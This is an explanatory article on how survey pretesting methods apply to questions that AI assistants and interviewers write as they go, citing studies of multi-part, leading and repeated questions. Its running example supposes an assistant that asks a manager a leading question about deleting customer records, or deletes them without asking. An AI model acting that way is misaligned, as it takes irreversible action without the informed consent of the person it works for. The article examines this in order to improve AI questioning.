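# How to check questions that an AI writes as it asks them

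## How are survey questions tested before use?

In survey research, a pretest is a trial of a question before researchers ask it of the people whose answers will count. The practice is nearly as old as the modern sample survey. *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser et al., 2004) dates it to the mid-1930s or shortly after. Pretesting assumes that the wording is written in advance and that everyone will get the same words. AI systems often work differently. They may write each question as they ask it, whether they are interviewing people for a study or asking a user what to do next. The methods for fixed questions are still the place to start, because most ideas for checking questions written this way borrow from them.

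Suppose an AI assistant that is tidying a company's customer database asks the manager in charge, "Shall I remove the outdated records so that the database stays accurate?" The manager is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for and whose answer it should follow. For now, we can treat the question as a fixed survey item, sent in the same words to the managers of several thousand companies.

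### Four steps from question to answer

Most pretesting relies on a model of how people answer questions. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, divide this process into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. The person works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, combines it into an estimate or opinion, and fits that to the available answers.

A question can fail at any of the four steps, and *Question Appraisal System QAS-99* (Willis and Lessler, 1999), a manual for people who review draft questions, has examples that fit each one. "Do you have a car?" can fail at comprehension because "you" might mean the whole household, "have" might include leasing, and the owner of a pickup truck may not know what to say. A question about days of work lost to illness in the past 12 months makes retrieval difficult, since the person must remember every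 episode and leave out earlier ones. Judgement fails when the question requires a hard calculation, such as the proportions of a working week spent walking, sitting and standing. The final step, giving an answer, fails when a professional American football player has to call himself "overweight, underweight, or about average", because he is at the right weight for his job but far from average, so none of the options is true.

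Most problems with survey questions seem to be problems of comprehension. Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005), in *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, sorted the faults that researchers had noted in 15 especially bad questions. About 69% concerned comprehension and communication, 18% retrieval, and 13% judgement and response together. Their coding scheme had more categories for comprehension than for anything else, which may partly explain why comprehension's share was so large.

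The customer-records question has a problem at every step. "Outdated" is undefined. It might mean that the address is wrong, that the customer has stopped buying, or that a newer copy exists. "Remove" may mean delete for good or move to an archive. To answer well, the manager has to recall who else in the company uses the old records, which may well include the accounts department. The manager then has to weigh a tidier database against whatever is lost, but the question mentions only the tidier database. "Shall I" invites a yes or a no and leaves no obvious room for "show me the list first".

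### Cognitive interviews

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks one person the draft question to find out how that person understands it and reaches an answer. Some researchers ask people to think aloud, either while they answer (concurrent) or by reconstructing their thoughts afterwards (retrospective). The interviewer usually adds follow-up questions, called probes, about things like what a term meant to the person, and may ask the person to restate the question in their own words.

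Researchers test survey questions in a small number of interviews. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Questionnaire Testing and Evaluation Methods for Censuses and Surveys* says that finding major problems takes at least about fifteen interviews, provided that people keep having the same problems. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong report that a round usually has 5 to 15 interviews, and they recommend at least two rounds so that researchers can reword the question and test the new version. An interview should last about an hour.

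The method would probably reveal problems with the customer-records question early. One manager, thinking aloud, might take "outdated" to mean email addresses that bounce. Another might take it to mean customers who have not ordered for two years. A third, asked to paraphrase the question, might say that the assistant wants to archive some old files. If all three said yes, their answers would be identical in the data, even though each had agreed to something different.

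Cibelli Hibben and de Jong point out, however, that laboratory participants probably think harder about the questions than ordinary respondents do and seldom break off. A manager with an hour set aside to discuss the word "outdated" is more likely to notice that it is ambiguous than one who answers between two meetings. Small samples also leave out unusual people and provide little evidence of how often a problem occurs. In work on how many interviews to hold, Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006) distinguish the number of different problems from the number of times each one occurs. Fifteen interviews may well reveal that "remove" is ambiguous without showing whether it will mislead one manager in five or one in fifty.

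### Expert review

Expert review tests questions without respondents. Specialists in questionnaire design read the draft and use their experience or a checklist to predict where people will go wrong. One well-known checklist, Willis and Lessler's QAS-99, has eight steps: reading, instructions, clarity, assumptions, knowledge and memory, sensitivity and bias, response categories, and anything else. The steps cover 26 named types of problem plus an "other". The reviewer circles yes or no for each and writes down the reason for every yes. The *Checklist to Evaluate the Quality of Questions* (2018), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, still recommends the same eight steps before formal field testing.

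A reviewer who ran the customer-records question through the form would circle yes at least three times:

- Code 3c, vagueness, covers both "outdated" and "remove".
- Code 4a, inappropriate assumptions, fits because the sentence presupposes that the database holds records nobody needs, and that taking them out makes it more accurate.
- Code 6c applies when the phrasing implies that one answer is preferable. "So that the database stays accurate" attaches a benefit to yes and none to no.

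The last of these closely resembles a question in the manual, "Did you use condoms as protection to prevent disease?", where stating the purpose makes yes the easy reply whatever the real reason was. This fault is arguably the most serious of the three, and cognitive interviews could miss it, because a manager can explain what "outdated" meant to them but is much less certain to be able to report that half a sentence swayed them.

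Expert review is quick and cheap, and it catches obvious errors before anyone spends money on respondents, but it is considered weak evidence. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Evaluating Survey Questions* (2016), an inventory of the methods that US agencies use, says it is not a scientific method, partly because reviewers apply no uniform criteria. The Census Bureau accepts it in place of tests with respondents only as a last resort, under extreme time pressure. Willis and Lessler acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about whether a question has a problem, but they advise reviewers to be strict.

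### Pilots, behaviour coding and split ballots

A pilot is a small trial run of the whole questionnaire, including its answer options and question order, under real conditions. Agencies use the word loosely, and some call it a field test or a dress rehearsal. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, small field tests are fast and cheap but can miss problems that affect only small groups in the sample. Large ones can catch such problems and support statistical analysis, but they rarely show why a question failed and are too slow for repeated rounds of revision.

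A pilot of the customer-records question might not reveal that managers misunderstood it. If 200 managers received it during ordinary work, 190 might say yes within seconds, and none might refuse or complain. Researchers would discover the misunderstanding only if they went back and asked which records the managers had expected to lose. Survey researchers call this respondent debriefing, and the Census Bureau reports samples from 20 people to several hundred. It works best when researchers already suspect what the problem is, because they have to write the debriefing questions too. Debriefing the interviewers is less reliable, because experienced interviewers sometimes reword a bad question out of habit without realising it.

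In behaviour coding, coders listen to interviews, live or on tape, and count signs of trouble, such as a respondent asking for clarification or interrupting before the question is over. Researchers call a question faulty when the rate of trouble reaches a cut-off, typically 15 to 20% according to Rothgeb and colleagues. The sample has to be large enough to cover each path through the questionnaire and each group of interest. The Census Bureau says the method's main blind spot is respondents who misread a question without showing it. For example, coders would mark a manager who asks "What do you mean by outdated?" but miss one who misunderstands the question and answers yes. The counts also seldom identify the cause of a problem.

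In a split-ballot experiment, which the Census Bureau calls a split panel test, researchers give two versions of a question to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. Half the managers might get the original question, and the other half might get this one: "Some customers have placed no order in the past three years. Should I delete their records for good, move them to an archive, or leave them where they are?" If 95% agree to removal in one group and only 30% choose deletion in the other, the wording strongly affects the answers. To determine which version people understood better, the researchers also need a standard that they fixed beforehand, such as the share of managers who ask for a deleted record back within a month. These two versions differ in several ways, so a gap between them would not show whether the definition, the extra options or the missing sales pitch caused it.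 Separating those effects takes more versions and more people, and the method is already expensive.

### How well the tests work

These methods mostly do not reveal the same faults. Rothgeb and colleagues took 83 questions on household expenses, transport and the environment to three research organisations. Three researchers at each used informal expert review, the QAS checklist and cognitive interviewing, rotating so that every method was applied to every questionnaire. With the checklist, the researchers found a problem 97.7% of the time. With expert review and with cognitive interviews, they found one about half the time, but often in different questions. The correlation between these two methods was only 0.27. Correlations between organisations ranged from 0.34 to 0.38.

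Some of this is probably noise, since each researcher held just three interviews. The questions may also have had so many faults that different reviewers correctly found different ones. The checklist result is partly due to the scoring, because a single yes out of 26 was enough to count a question as faulty. Even so, a checklist that nearly every question fails is more useful for showing where to look for faults than for deciding which questions to drop.

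*Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) added quantitative measures. It tested 15 questions in five sets of three, each set aimed at the same underlying fact or attitude. Four experts rated the questions, and interviewers held 45 cognitive interviews. Web surveys with thousands of respondents then supplied estimates of validity (whether answers correlate with those to related questions), of error rates from a statistical model and, for six of the questions, of reliability (whether people answer alike five weeks later). The methods ranked the questions within each set quite differently, although the expert ratings largely agreed with the modelled error rates, and the cognitive interviews with the validity estimates. The methods therefore have some value, but a question that passes one may well fail another.

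Pretests appear to be better at finding problems in questions than at fixing them. The evidence on fixes is thinner, and Yan and colleagues summarise most of it. In an experiment by Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis (2004), questions that had looked bad in pretests also caused trouble in the field. Interviewers thought that respondents had fewer difficulties with the revised versions, but reported more difficulties of their own, and the drops in unanswered questions and in coded problem behaviour were not statistically significant. DeMaio and Landreth (2004) had three teams test and revise a questionnaire, and only one team's revision had fewer problems than the original.

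### One repair for everyone

Testing is worth the effort because a fault found once can be fixed for everyone who will be asked. If two rounds of cognitive interviews on the customer-records question take 60 hours of work, including recruitment and analysis, and the question then goes to 5,000 managers, the testing takes about 43 seconds of work per manager.

More generally, let *N* be the number of people who get the question, *p* the share whom the fault would mislead, *h* the average harm to each of them, *r* the chance that the repair works and *C* the effort the test takes. Testing is worthwhile when *N × p × h × r* is greater than *C*. If the fault misleads one manager in ten, and each of those spends an hour restoring records, the original wording wastes 500 hours across the 5,000 managers. The 60-hour test is worthwhile even if the repair has only a one in five chance of working.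 Survey researchers can therefore accept imperfect methods. When a question goes to only one manager, the expected waste is six minutes, so a 60-hour test isn't worthwhile unless a wrong answer would do enormous harm.

Adding up answers from *N* people is valid only if they are all asked the question in the same words. In the first step of Willis and Lessler's checklist, a reviewer checks whether interviewers can read the question the same way to every respondent. Under code 1c, the reviewer marks any question that is not fully scripted as a problem.

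## What is lost, and what is gained, when the wording is no longer fixed?

An AI that writes its questions as it goes has no script, so it would get a mark under code 1c every time. Generated wording also breaks or weakens all five assumptions that a pretest makes about the question and the people who answer it. Some of the losses matter mainly to researchers who pool answers from many people, while others are worse when an assistant asks one person and then acts. There are also gains, which survey researchers were arguing about decades before language models could ask the questions.

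### Five assumptions behind a pretest

The most basic assumption is that the wording exists before anyone asks the question. The assistant in the customer database writes "Shall I remove the outdated records so that the database stays accurate?" only after reading the files and the manager's last message. With different files, or on another run, it might write "Do you want me to clean up the inactive accounts?" Reviewers can't put either sentence through a checklist in advance. They can examine the question generator (the model together with its instructions, context and settings), but a good result doesn't guarantee that the next question will be good.

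A pretest also depends on asking many people the same question, which spreads its cost over all of them. If every manager gets a different question, finding out that "outdated" is ambiguous helps only those whose question contains the word, and the *N* in the cost calculation falls from 5,000 to close to 1.

Human interviewers often change the wording of questions, even in official surveys. Yu, Terry and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Interviewer Perceptions and Interviewer-Respondent Interactions*, analysed recordings of three questions from a large US government survey of household income, with about 200 cases for each. Interviewers read the questions exactly as written in only 26 to 56% of cases, and in 19 to 61% they made changes big enough to alter the meaning. Coders can measure how far an interviewer departs from a script, but a question that an AI generates has no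 script to compare it with.

Earlier questions can also affect how people understand later ones, so a pilot runs the whole questionnaire in order. Suppose an AI could plausibly ask any of five questions at each of ten turns. There would be 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible conversations. By the sixth turn there would be 15,625 possible sequences, more than three for each of the 5,000 managers. Testing every complete sequence with 15 cognitive interviews would take about 146 million interviews.

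Ordinary questionnaires branch too, and ten yes-or-no filters can produce 1,024 routes. But their designers wrote every question in advance, and may have only a few dozen to test. Likewise, if an AI picked from a fixed list of five questions at each of ten turns, there would be only 50 to test, whatever order they came in. If it words each question to suit everything said before, there could be up to about 12.2 million different questions. A few sequences would probably be far more common than the rest, so covering typical conversations would take less work than these figures suggest, but the rare conversations would remain untested.

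The fourth assumption is that respondents can stand in for one another. A volunteer can tell researchers what "household furniture" means to them, and other people will often understand it in much the same way. But the customer-records question depends on one company's files, who uses them, and what the manager and the assistant have said in the past hour. A volunteer would need to know all of that to understand the question as the manager does. The manager is the best person to test the question on, but testing it on the manager would mean asking it.

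Surveys average errors over many answers, so variable wording can help. Suppose each of 5,000 managers gets a different wording, and each wording randomly raises or lowers the chance of a yes by 10 percentage points. These shifts nearly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.14 points in the overall result. A fixed question that moves everyone 10 points towards yes leaves an error of 10 points, no matter how many people answer. The advantage of variable wording disappears if the AI's questions tend to lean the same way. For example, an AI that usually attaches a benefit to yes, as in "so that the database stays accurate", will push the whole sample towards yes even if every question is worded differently.

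### Many respondents or one principal

Suppose a company has an AI interviewer ask 5,000 former customers why they left, and wants to report the share who left because of price. If the AI asks some of them "Was it too expensive?" and others "What made you leave?", the reported share mixes two measurements. If younger customers tend to get the first question, the wording alone may explain a difference between age groups. Failing to repeat the same question is therefore a serious problem here, while a single misunderstanding would change the share by only 0.02 percentage points.

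The assistant with one principal, by contrast, loses almost nothing when the wording varies, because nobody needs to compare the manager's answer with those of 4,999 other managers. But if the manager says yes while thinking of bounced email addresses, and the assistant deletes every customer who hasn't ordered for two years, there are no other answers to average out the mistake. The assistant should therefore care much more about whether this manager understood the question than about whether the question is comparable.

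The two settings also differ in whose meaning counts. In a survey, the researchers decide what "furniture" includes, and a good explanation gets the respondent to use their definition. With an assistant, the manager's wishes are supposed to decide. Explaining that by "outdated" it means no orders for two years is useful, because the manager then knows what a yes will do. But if the manager just adopts the assistant's definition, they may be agreeing to a plan they would never have proposed.

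### The case against fixed wording

*Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews* (Suchman and Jordan, 1990), the best-known criticism of fixed wording, argues that a standardised interview relies on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. In ordinary conversation, a person who isn't sure what a question means can ask, and the two speakers sort it out. A strictly standardised interviewer may only repeat the question, repeat the answer options or probe neutrally, for example by telling the respondent to go by "whatever it means to you". Suchman and Jordan proposed that researchers standardise the meaning of a question and let interviewers use whatever words convey it. This approach became known as conversational interviewing.

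The psychologists Frederick Conrad and Michael Schober tested the idea in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. Their paper *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* reports that 22 professional telephone interviewers held 43 interviews, using 12 pretested questions from major US government surveys. Respondents answered questions about fictional situations shown in floor plans, receipts and short descriptions, so the researchers knew every correct answer. Half the interviewers kept strictly to the script. The others read each question as written and could then say anything that would help the respondent understand it as its designers intended.

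The researchers made half of the situations simple and half complicated. One question asked how many half bathrooms a house had. In the simple version, the floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink, which plainly counts as one. In the complicated version, the room had only one fixture. The official definition requires two, so a respondent who didn't know it could only guess.

| | Strictly standardised | Conversational |
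|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, simple cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.41 minutes | 11.47 minutes |

Conversation greatly improved accuracy in the complicated cases but made almost no difference in the simple ones, so how much it would help a real survey depends on how often people's circumstances are complicated. If one answer in ten involved complicated circumstances, then by these figures overall accuracy would rise from about 90% to about 97%. That is a much smaller gain than in the complicated cases alone, and the interviews would take three times as long.

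In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) tested whether ordinary life is complicated enough to matter. Interviewers called 227 people across the United States twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions on housing and purchases. The first interview was always standardised, while the second was standardised for 118 people and conversational for 109. Respondents changed 11.0% of their answers when the second interview was standardised and 21.8% when it was conversational. The changes seem to have been improvements. Only 57% of the purchases listed in standardised interviews fitted the official definition of what people had been asked about, compared with 95% in conversational ones. One respondent first said that five people lived in the home, despite hesitating over a sister at college, but changed the answer to four when a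 second interviewer explained that students living away didn't count.

All ten questions had already been pretested, and the remaining mistakes show where more testing could have helped. For the question about moving expenses, 130 of the 139 misunderstandings arose because people counted either the cost of getting themselves to the new home or do-it-yourself costs such as truck rental. Adding a few words to the question could have prevented most of these. For household furniture, however, mistakes and inconsistencies were spread over 23 of the 26 parts of the definition, and a question that dealt with all of them would be too long to follow. Pretests can fix a misunderstanding that many people share, but they help much less when each person is confused about something different.

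A large field experiment in Germany then compared the two styles face to face. *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) found that conversational interviewing gave better answers there too. The respondents came from a government database of employment histories, so the researchers could check many of their answers against official records, which Conrad and Schober had been unable to do in American homes.

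### The standardisers' case

Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione argued for strict standardisation in a 1990 book. As Conrad and Schober summarise their argument, an interviewer who explains a question may explain it wrongly or push the respondent towards an answer. Interviewers will do this in different ways, so the results will partly reflect who asked. If every respondent hears the same words and nothing else, interviewers have little chance to distort the answers.

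The American recordings suggest that these fears are reasonable. One question asked how much the household had spent on non-prescription healthcare products. When interviewers read it exactly, 77% of respondents answered in the required format, compared with 48% when interviewers simplified it. The interviewers may have simplified it for people who were already struggling, so the change of wording may not have caused the whole gap. Simplifying a question about trouble paying the rent made no difference. Yu and colleagues also classed 47 of the 121 follow-ups to the healthcare question as suggestive, meaning that they pointed towards a particular answer. Their example of a suggestive follow-up is telling the respondent that most people spend about 50 dollars.

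Trained conversational interviewers did better. In the laboratory, they gave some inaccurate information in 7% of the cases where they explained anything. In the household study, they gave a wrong definition for five of the 121 questions where they offered one. But only five interviewers used the method in that study, and a large workforce might not be as careful.

The German experiment tested whether results depend more on who asks when interviewers use a conversational style. It had 60 interviewers in 15 areas. In each area, two were trained in the conversational style and two in the standardised one, and the researchers assigned the sampled people to interviewers at random. West (2019) reports in *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups* that the conversational style significantly increased the differences between interviewers on only 5 of 55 items,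 and that the gain in accuracy on those items more than made up for it. He also warns that the increase can be substantial where it occurs, as it was when people reported their longest period of employment in the past 20 years. Interviewers using the standardised style also differed from one another, and according to a companion paper by West, Conrad and colleagues, errors in the answers themselves tended to be the main source of these differences under both styles.

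On this evidence, the standardisers are right that improvisation adds error, but they seem to have overestimated how much. Their objection about time is stronger, because conversational interviews in the household study took a median of 9 minutes instead of 5, and much of the explaining was unnecessary. In a transcribed subset, interviewers intervened on 143 questions, and 108 of the answers stayed the same as the week before. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018), in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, likewise found that the German interviewers clarified questions when there was no sign of confusion. Waiting for people to ask would take less time, but in the American subset respondents explicitly asked for help on only 6 of 165 questions.

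Conversation adds much less total time when an assistant has one principal than when a survey has thousands of respondents. In the laboratory, it added about eight minutes to 12 questions, or 40 seconds per question. Across 5,000 respondents, eight minutes each comes to about 670 hours. For one manager, 40 seconds of clarification saves time overall if it prevents even an eighth of the six minutes that the misleading wording would waste on average.

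None of these experiments tested an AI that writes every question from scratch, so they are limited evidence for either side. The conversational interviewers read a pretested question word for word before adding anything of their own. They also had about an hour of training on official definitions, so they knew what the question was meant to mean. The results support asking a fixed question and then explaining it freely. An AI that writes both the question and the explanation may have no settled definition to explain. If the assistant hasn't decided which records it would delete, it can give the manager a fluent explanation of "outdated" that has little to do with what it later does.

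The subject matter is different as well. Conrad and Schober limited their claims to factual questions that aren't sensitive, because they thought it was unclear whether an interviewer could explain an opinion question without influencing the answer. But *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Hubbard and colleagues in which the method improved answers to opinion questions too. The customer-records question asks the manager for a decision, which is not a fact and not quite an opinion, and any explanation of the options may change that decision.

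An AI interviewer also changes the standardisers' worry about differences between interviewers, because there may be only one. Survey statisticians use a correlation, *ρ*, to measure how much more the answers collected by the same interviewer resemble one another than they would by chance. If each interviewer questions *m* people, the variance of an average grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For illustration, assume that there are 1,800 interviews and that *ρ* is 0.02. If 60 interviewers question 30 people each, the factor is 1.58, and the interviews carry about as much information as 1,140 independent ones. If one interviewer questions everybody, the factor is about 37, and the interviews carry only about as much information as 49 independent ones.

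A single AI model that interviews the whole sample may behave more consistently than any group of people. But any slant it has arguably affects every interview, and researchers can't detect it from the answers alone because they have no answers from a second interviewer to compare them with.

### What generated follow-ups add

As a compromise, many AI interviewers ask everyone the same opening question, worded by the researchers, and generate only the follow-ups. The first answers can then be compared across people, and the AI can still ask about what each person wrote.

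Experiments suggest that such follow-ups draw out more detail. *From Prompts to Probes*, a conference paper, compared ways of following up open answers in a chatbot survey with 151 participants. Follow-ups that took account of the context led to significantly longer answers that covered more themes. In an experiment with 1,800 participants, Barari and colleagues found that AI-generated follow-ups made answers to opinion questions more specific and better explained, but the average chat took six minutes instead of three.

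In *Dynamic Surveys*, Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues (2026) describe a survey tool they built around GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and tried on 93 students. When one student complained that some engineering courses were out of date, the model asked which ones and what should be added to them. The student named the courses on AI and language processing, and suggested teaching students to build their own chatbot. A department could act on this extra detail, whereas the first answer was only a general complaint. The evidence that the tool produced more thoughtful answers overall is weaker, since it comes largely from what students said about their own experience.

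More detailed answers are not necessarily more accurate. Conrad and Schober could check answers against a fictional floor plan or an official definition. There is no such standard for an answer's length or number of themes, and people asked to say more usually will, whether or not they have anything to add. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) review AI voice interviewers in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* and describe the research on the quality and usefulness of generated follow-ups as inconclusive.

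The students' survey also shows how easily a helpful follow-up can break the ordinary rule of asking one thing at a time. The model asked in a single turn which courses were outdated and what to put in them. This student answered both questions, but another might have answered only the second, and the department would then have had a list of new topics without knowing which courses they were for.

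## What faults turn up in questions that AI systems write as they go?

The best-documented fault in AI-generated questions, from the students' survey, is asking several things in one turn. Other faults may be just as common, but many are harder to count because a reader can't find them in the wording alone.

### Text, context and understanding

A reviewer can find some faults by reading only the question. In the customer-records question, for example, the wording encourages a yes and "outdated" is vague. Multi-part questions are usually easy to spot this way too.

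Reviewers can spot other faults only if they also know the context. For example, they have to check the files to find out whether some records are outdated, as the question assumes. A reviewer who doesn't know that the company has an archive won't notice that the question leaves out archiving as an option. A reviewer who reads only the question also can't tell that the manager answered it ten minutes ago.

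The remaining faults depend on how the person understands the question. If the manager is thinking of bounced email addresses, neither the question's wording nor the files will show it.

Context can also show that a question that looks faulty is sound. If the manager has just said "by outdated I mean no orders since 2020", the word "outdated" is no longer vague, and a reviewer who sees only the question will wrongly flag it.

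### Several questions in one turn

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of multi-part questions. The researchers built InterviewBot, a voice interviewer that ran on a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from June 2025, and had it interview 15 students about their use of AI tools. They wrote an outline and instructed the model to ask one question at a time, but it worded most of the questions itself. Nobody could step in during an interview, whereas in some other studies a person relays the AI's questions.

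Two researchers then coded all 428 of the bot's turns. Of these, 230 contained a question, and 66 of the 230 (28.7%) contained at least two. Only 21 were probes that asked for an example or more detail. Students often answered just the first part of a multi-part question, so the bot didn't get the rest.

The 21 is a minimum, because the researchers put any turn with several questions in the multi-part category, even if one of them was a probe. The 66 probably includes some harmless turns. In one excerpt, the bot asks a student two questions that one answer could cover: how the student thinks AI might enter the workplace, and whether the student can imagine AI changing jobs in the field.

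The 28.7% figure shouldn't be treated as a general fault rate for AI interviewers. The students were mostly undergraduates at one American university, and the researchers deliberately used a single, simple prompt to see how one model behaved by default. If every turn were independent, sampling error alone would give a range of about 23 to 35%, and the true range is wider because the turns come from only 15 conversations. The two coders settled their disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate an inter-rater coefficient, which would have shown how far they agreed beyond chance. The missing coefficient matters more for the probes than for the multi-part questions, which take less judgement to identify.

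Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, found the same fault in a text chatbot they built on GPT-4o to interview people about software they want. During testing, the chatbot overwhelmed people with several questions at once, so the researchers told it to ask one at a time, or two if they concerned the same topic. In a published excerpt, it still asks a ski resort's owner four things in one turn: how many staff will use the system, what their roles are, whether they need different levels of access, and which levels.

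Korn and his co-authors then ran 33 interviews in which students played the owner of a ski resort or a hair salon. Student reviewers rated the transcripts against a list of common interviewer mistakes. The ratings were similar to those from an earlier study, in which trained students had held 18 interviews themselves. But the list came from research on human interviewers and did not include asking several questions at once, so the comparison is weak evidence about that fault, which the researchers had noticed in testing.

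Newer models ask multi-part questions too. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks for AI agents and let each agent question a simulated user. Another language model then checked the questions for faults. Among the trials in which an agent asked anything, between 45% (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) and 97% (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) had at least one badly formed question, mostly because the agents combined several questions. These are shares of trials rather than of questions, so they aren't comparable with InterviewBot's 28.7%.

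A multi-part question may also do less harm in writing than in speech. When the chatbot sent the ski resort's owner a numbered list, the owner replied using the same numbers. An assistant could reasonably ask the manager in one message whether to delete or archive the records and how many years to keep, since two interruptions might be worse than one. "Shall I remove the old records and update the mailing list?" is riskier, because a plain yes might refer to either part or to both.

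### Telling the model what to avoid

Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, tested whether GPT-4o writes worse follow-up questions than trained interviewers, and whether a list of mistakes helps it write better ones. Four interviewers with experience in the software industry held 14 interviews about how people find things like apartments and hiking trails. The researchers picked 20 follow-up questions from the transcripts and had GPT-4o write its own question at each of those points, with no advice about good wording. One group of 64 people rated the interviewers' questions and another 64 rated GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's questions scored 0.2 points higher on each of the six-point scales for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

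The researchers then listed 14 common mistakes, such as using jargon or failing to ask about alternatives. GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions meant to avoid one specified mistake. Raters thought GPT-4o's question avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs. This is fairly weak evidence about interviewers in general, because one analyst wrote all the human questions and each pair seems to have had only one rater.

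When GPT-4o had to avoid all 14 mistakes at once, only one of its 30 questions did so, although 28 avoided at least 11. GPT-4o, which appears to have marked its own work, found 66 faults in 420 checks of these questions, compared with 163 in the interviewers' originals. The number of questions open to several interpretations fell from 27 in the originals to 2, but the number that mixed several requirements stayed at 12 out of 30.

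The list itself may be part of the problem. Five of the 14 mistakes are failures to ask about something, such as an unclear remark, a contradiction or an unstated assumption. A question that covers all five will probably have multiple parts, which is another mistake on the list. Anyone who gives a model a long set of rules for good questions should check whether one question can satisfy them all.

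### Leading and vague questions

InterviewBot often commented on an answer before asking the next question. After one student suggested that companies might train new employees with AI simulations, the bot replied that this could speed up learning and improve accuracy in some fields. It then asked about possible downsides. The bot had already given an opinion by then, although the question looks balanced on its own. Zhang and colleagues noticed this pattern but had no code for it, so they don't report how often it happened.

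Whether such a remark makes the turn leading depends on the definition. The rubric in *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on another AI interviewer, counts as leading any utterance that evaluates the person's response. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts utterances that suggest a desired answer, contain an assumption or steer the person. Praise such as "great examples" would be leading under the first definition but perhaps not the second.

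Ivey's group measured leading and unclear questions on a much larger scale. Five AI interviewers, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, interviewed 450 people about weight management, Asian American politics or the use of AI at work. A language model counted the faults, and three people with experience in qualitative research checked a sample of excerpts. Their agreement with one another on five measures of interviewer behaviour, including leading and unclear questions, ranged from 0.62 to 0.70, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So even experienced researchers quite often disagree about these judgements. The study had no human interviewers, so it can't show whether AI systems ask more leading questions than people do.

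Suggestions are another borderline case. When the LLMREI chatbot used the shorter of its two prompts, about 15% of its questions introduced an idea that the person hadn't mentioned, such as appointment reminders or a loyalty scheme for the salon. Korn and colleagues report that these suggestions sometimes steered the conversation, but that some people asked for them. An assistant that offers to archive the customer records also introduces a new idea, and in that case the suggestion supplies a missing option. Counting every suggestion as a fault would therefore push the AI to leave useful choices out of its questions.

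### Faults that only the context reveals

Ivey and colleagues read the eight interviews that people had rated worst for each of their five AI interviewers, and found that the most common failure was repetition. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". A checker who saw each question separately would miss this fault, because a repeated question can be well worded.

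Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Can AI interview?* with a small open model run on their own computers. On the first day of their experiment, the model repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long off-topic passages. They discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system, so their comparison of 41 AI-led and human-led interviews with students leaves out the worst behaviour they saw. They also measured the quality of the answers, not faults in the questions.

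Assistants often ask about things that the user has already told them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different personalities. Of the agents' 609 questions, 53% were about a requirement that the user had already stated, 24% were about one that the user had left out, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been justified, because many questions on tasks that required an action were requests for confirmation, and some users had asked to review things first.

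An agent can ask about the right thing and still fail. In one typical case from the same benchmark, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. No check of the question's wording would have caught the fault, which was missing context. The agent could have looked at the website first and then asked whether 2024 would do. When agents asked about an omitted requirement in information-finding tasks, they eventually met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

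The context also includes what the person knows. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software work, users can answer questions about behaviour they have observed, if the questions suit their technical level, but not questions about a program's internal state. The manager can probably say which customers still matter to the sales team, but may not know which database tables refer to those customers' records.

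There is much less evidence about false premises and missing options. *InterviewPlayground* includes assumptions in its definition of leading questions, but a judge who reads only the transcript can't check whether an assumption is true. Nobody seems to have published a separate rate for either fault, so the year question is a useful example of such failures but doesn't show how common they are.

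### When an assistant doesn't ask

The assistant might also delete the records without asking anything. Checking its questions would never reveal this, so researchers have to start from situations in which they know that something is missing. Pu and colleagues did this with three sets of tasks. They recorded how often each model asked its simulated user at least one question:

| Model | Tool-use tasks | Office tasks | Coding tasks |
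|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Agents could sometimes work out the missing detail themselves, so the ideal rate of asking is below 100%. In earlier trials of the 100 coding tasks, agents without the detail had always failed 31 and had reliably inferred it in 35. By that standard, Gemini 3 Flash asked too little and GPT-5.2 probably asked more than it needed to. But asking helped GPT-5.2, which raised the share of coding tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts from 69% to 91%. It also improved on the tool-use tasks, but gained less per question than any other model.

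More recent models can still rarely ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of its attempts at information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model stayed below 5%. The tasks and simulated users differed from those used with GPT-5.2, so these figures don't show that agents have become worse at asking since then.

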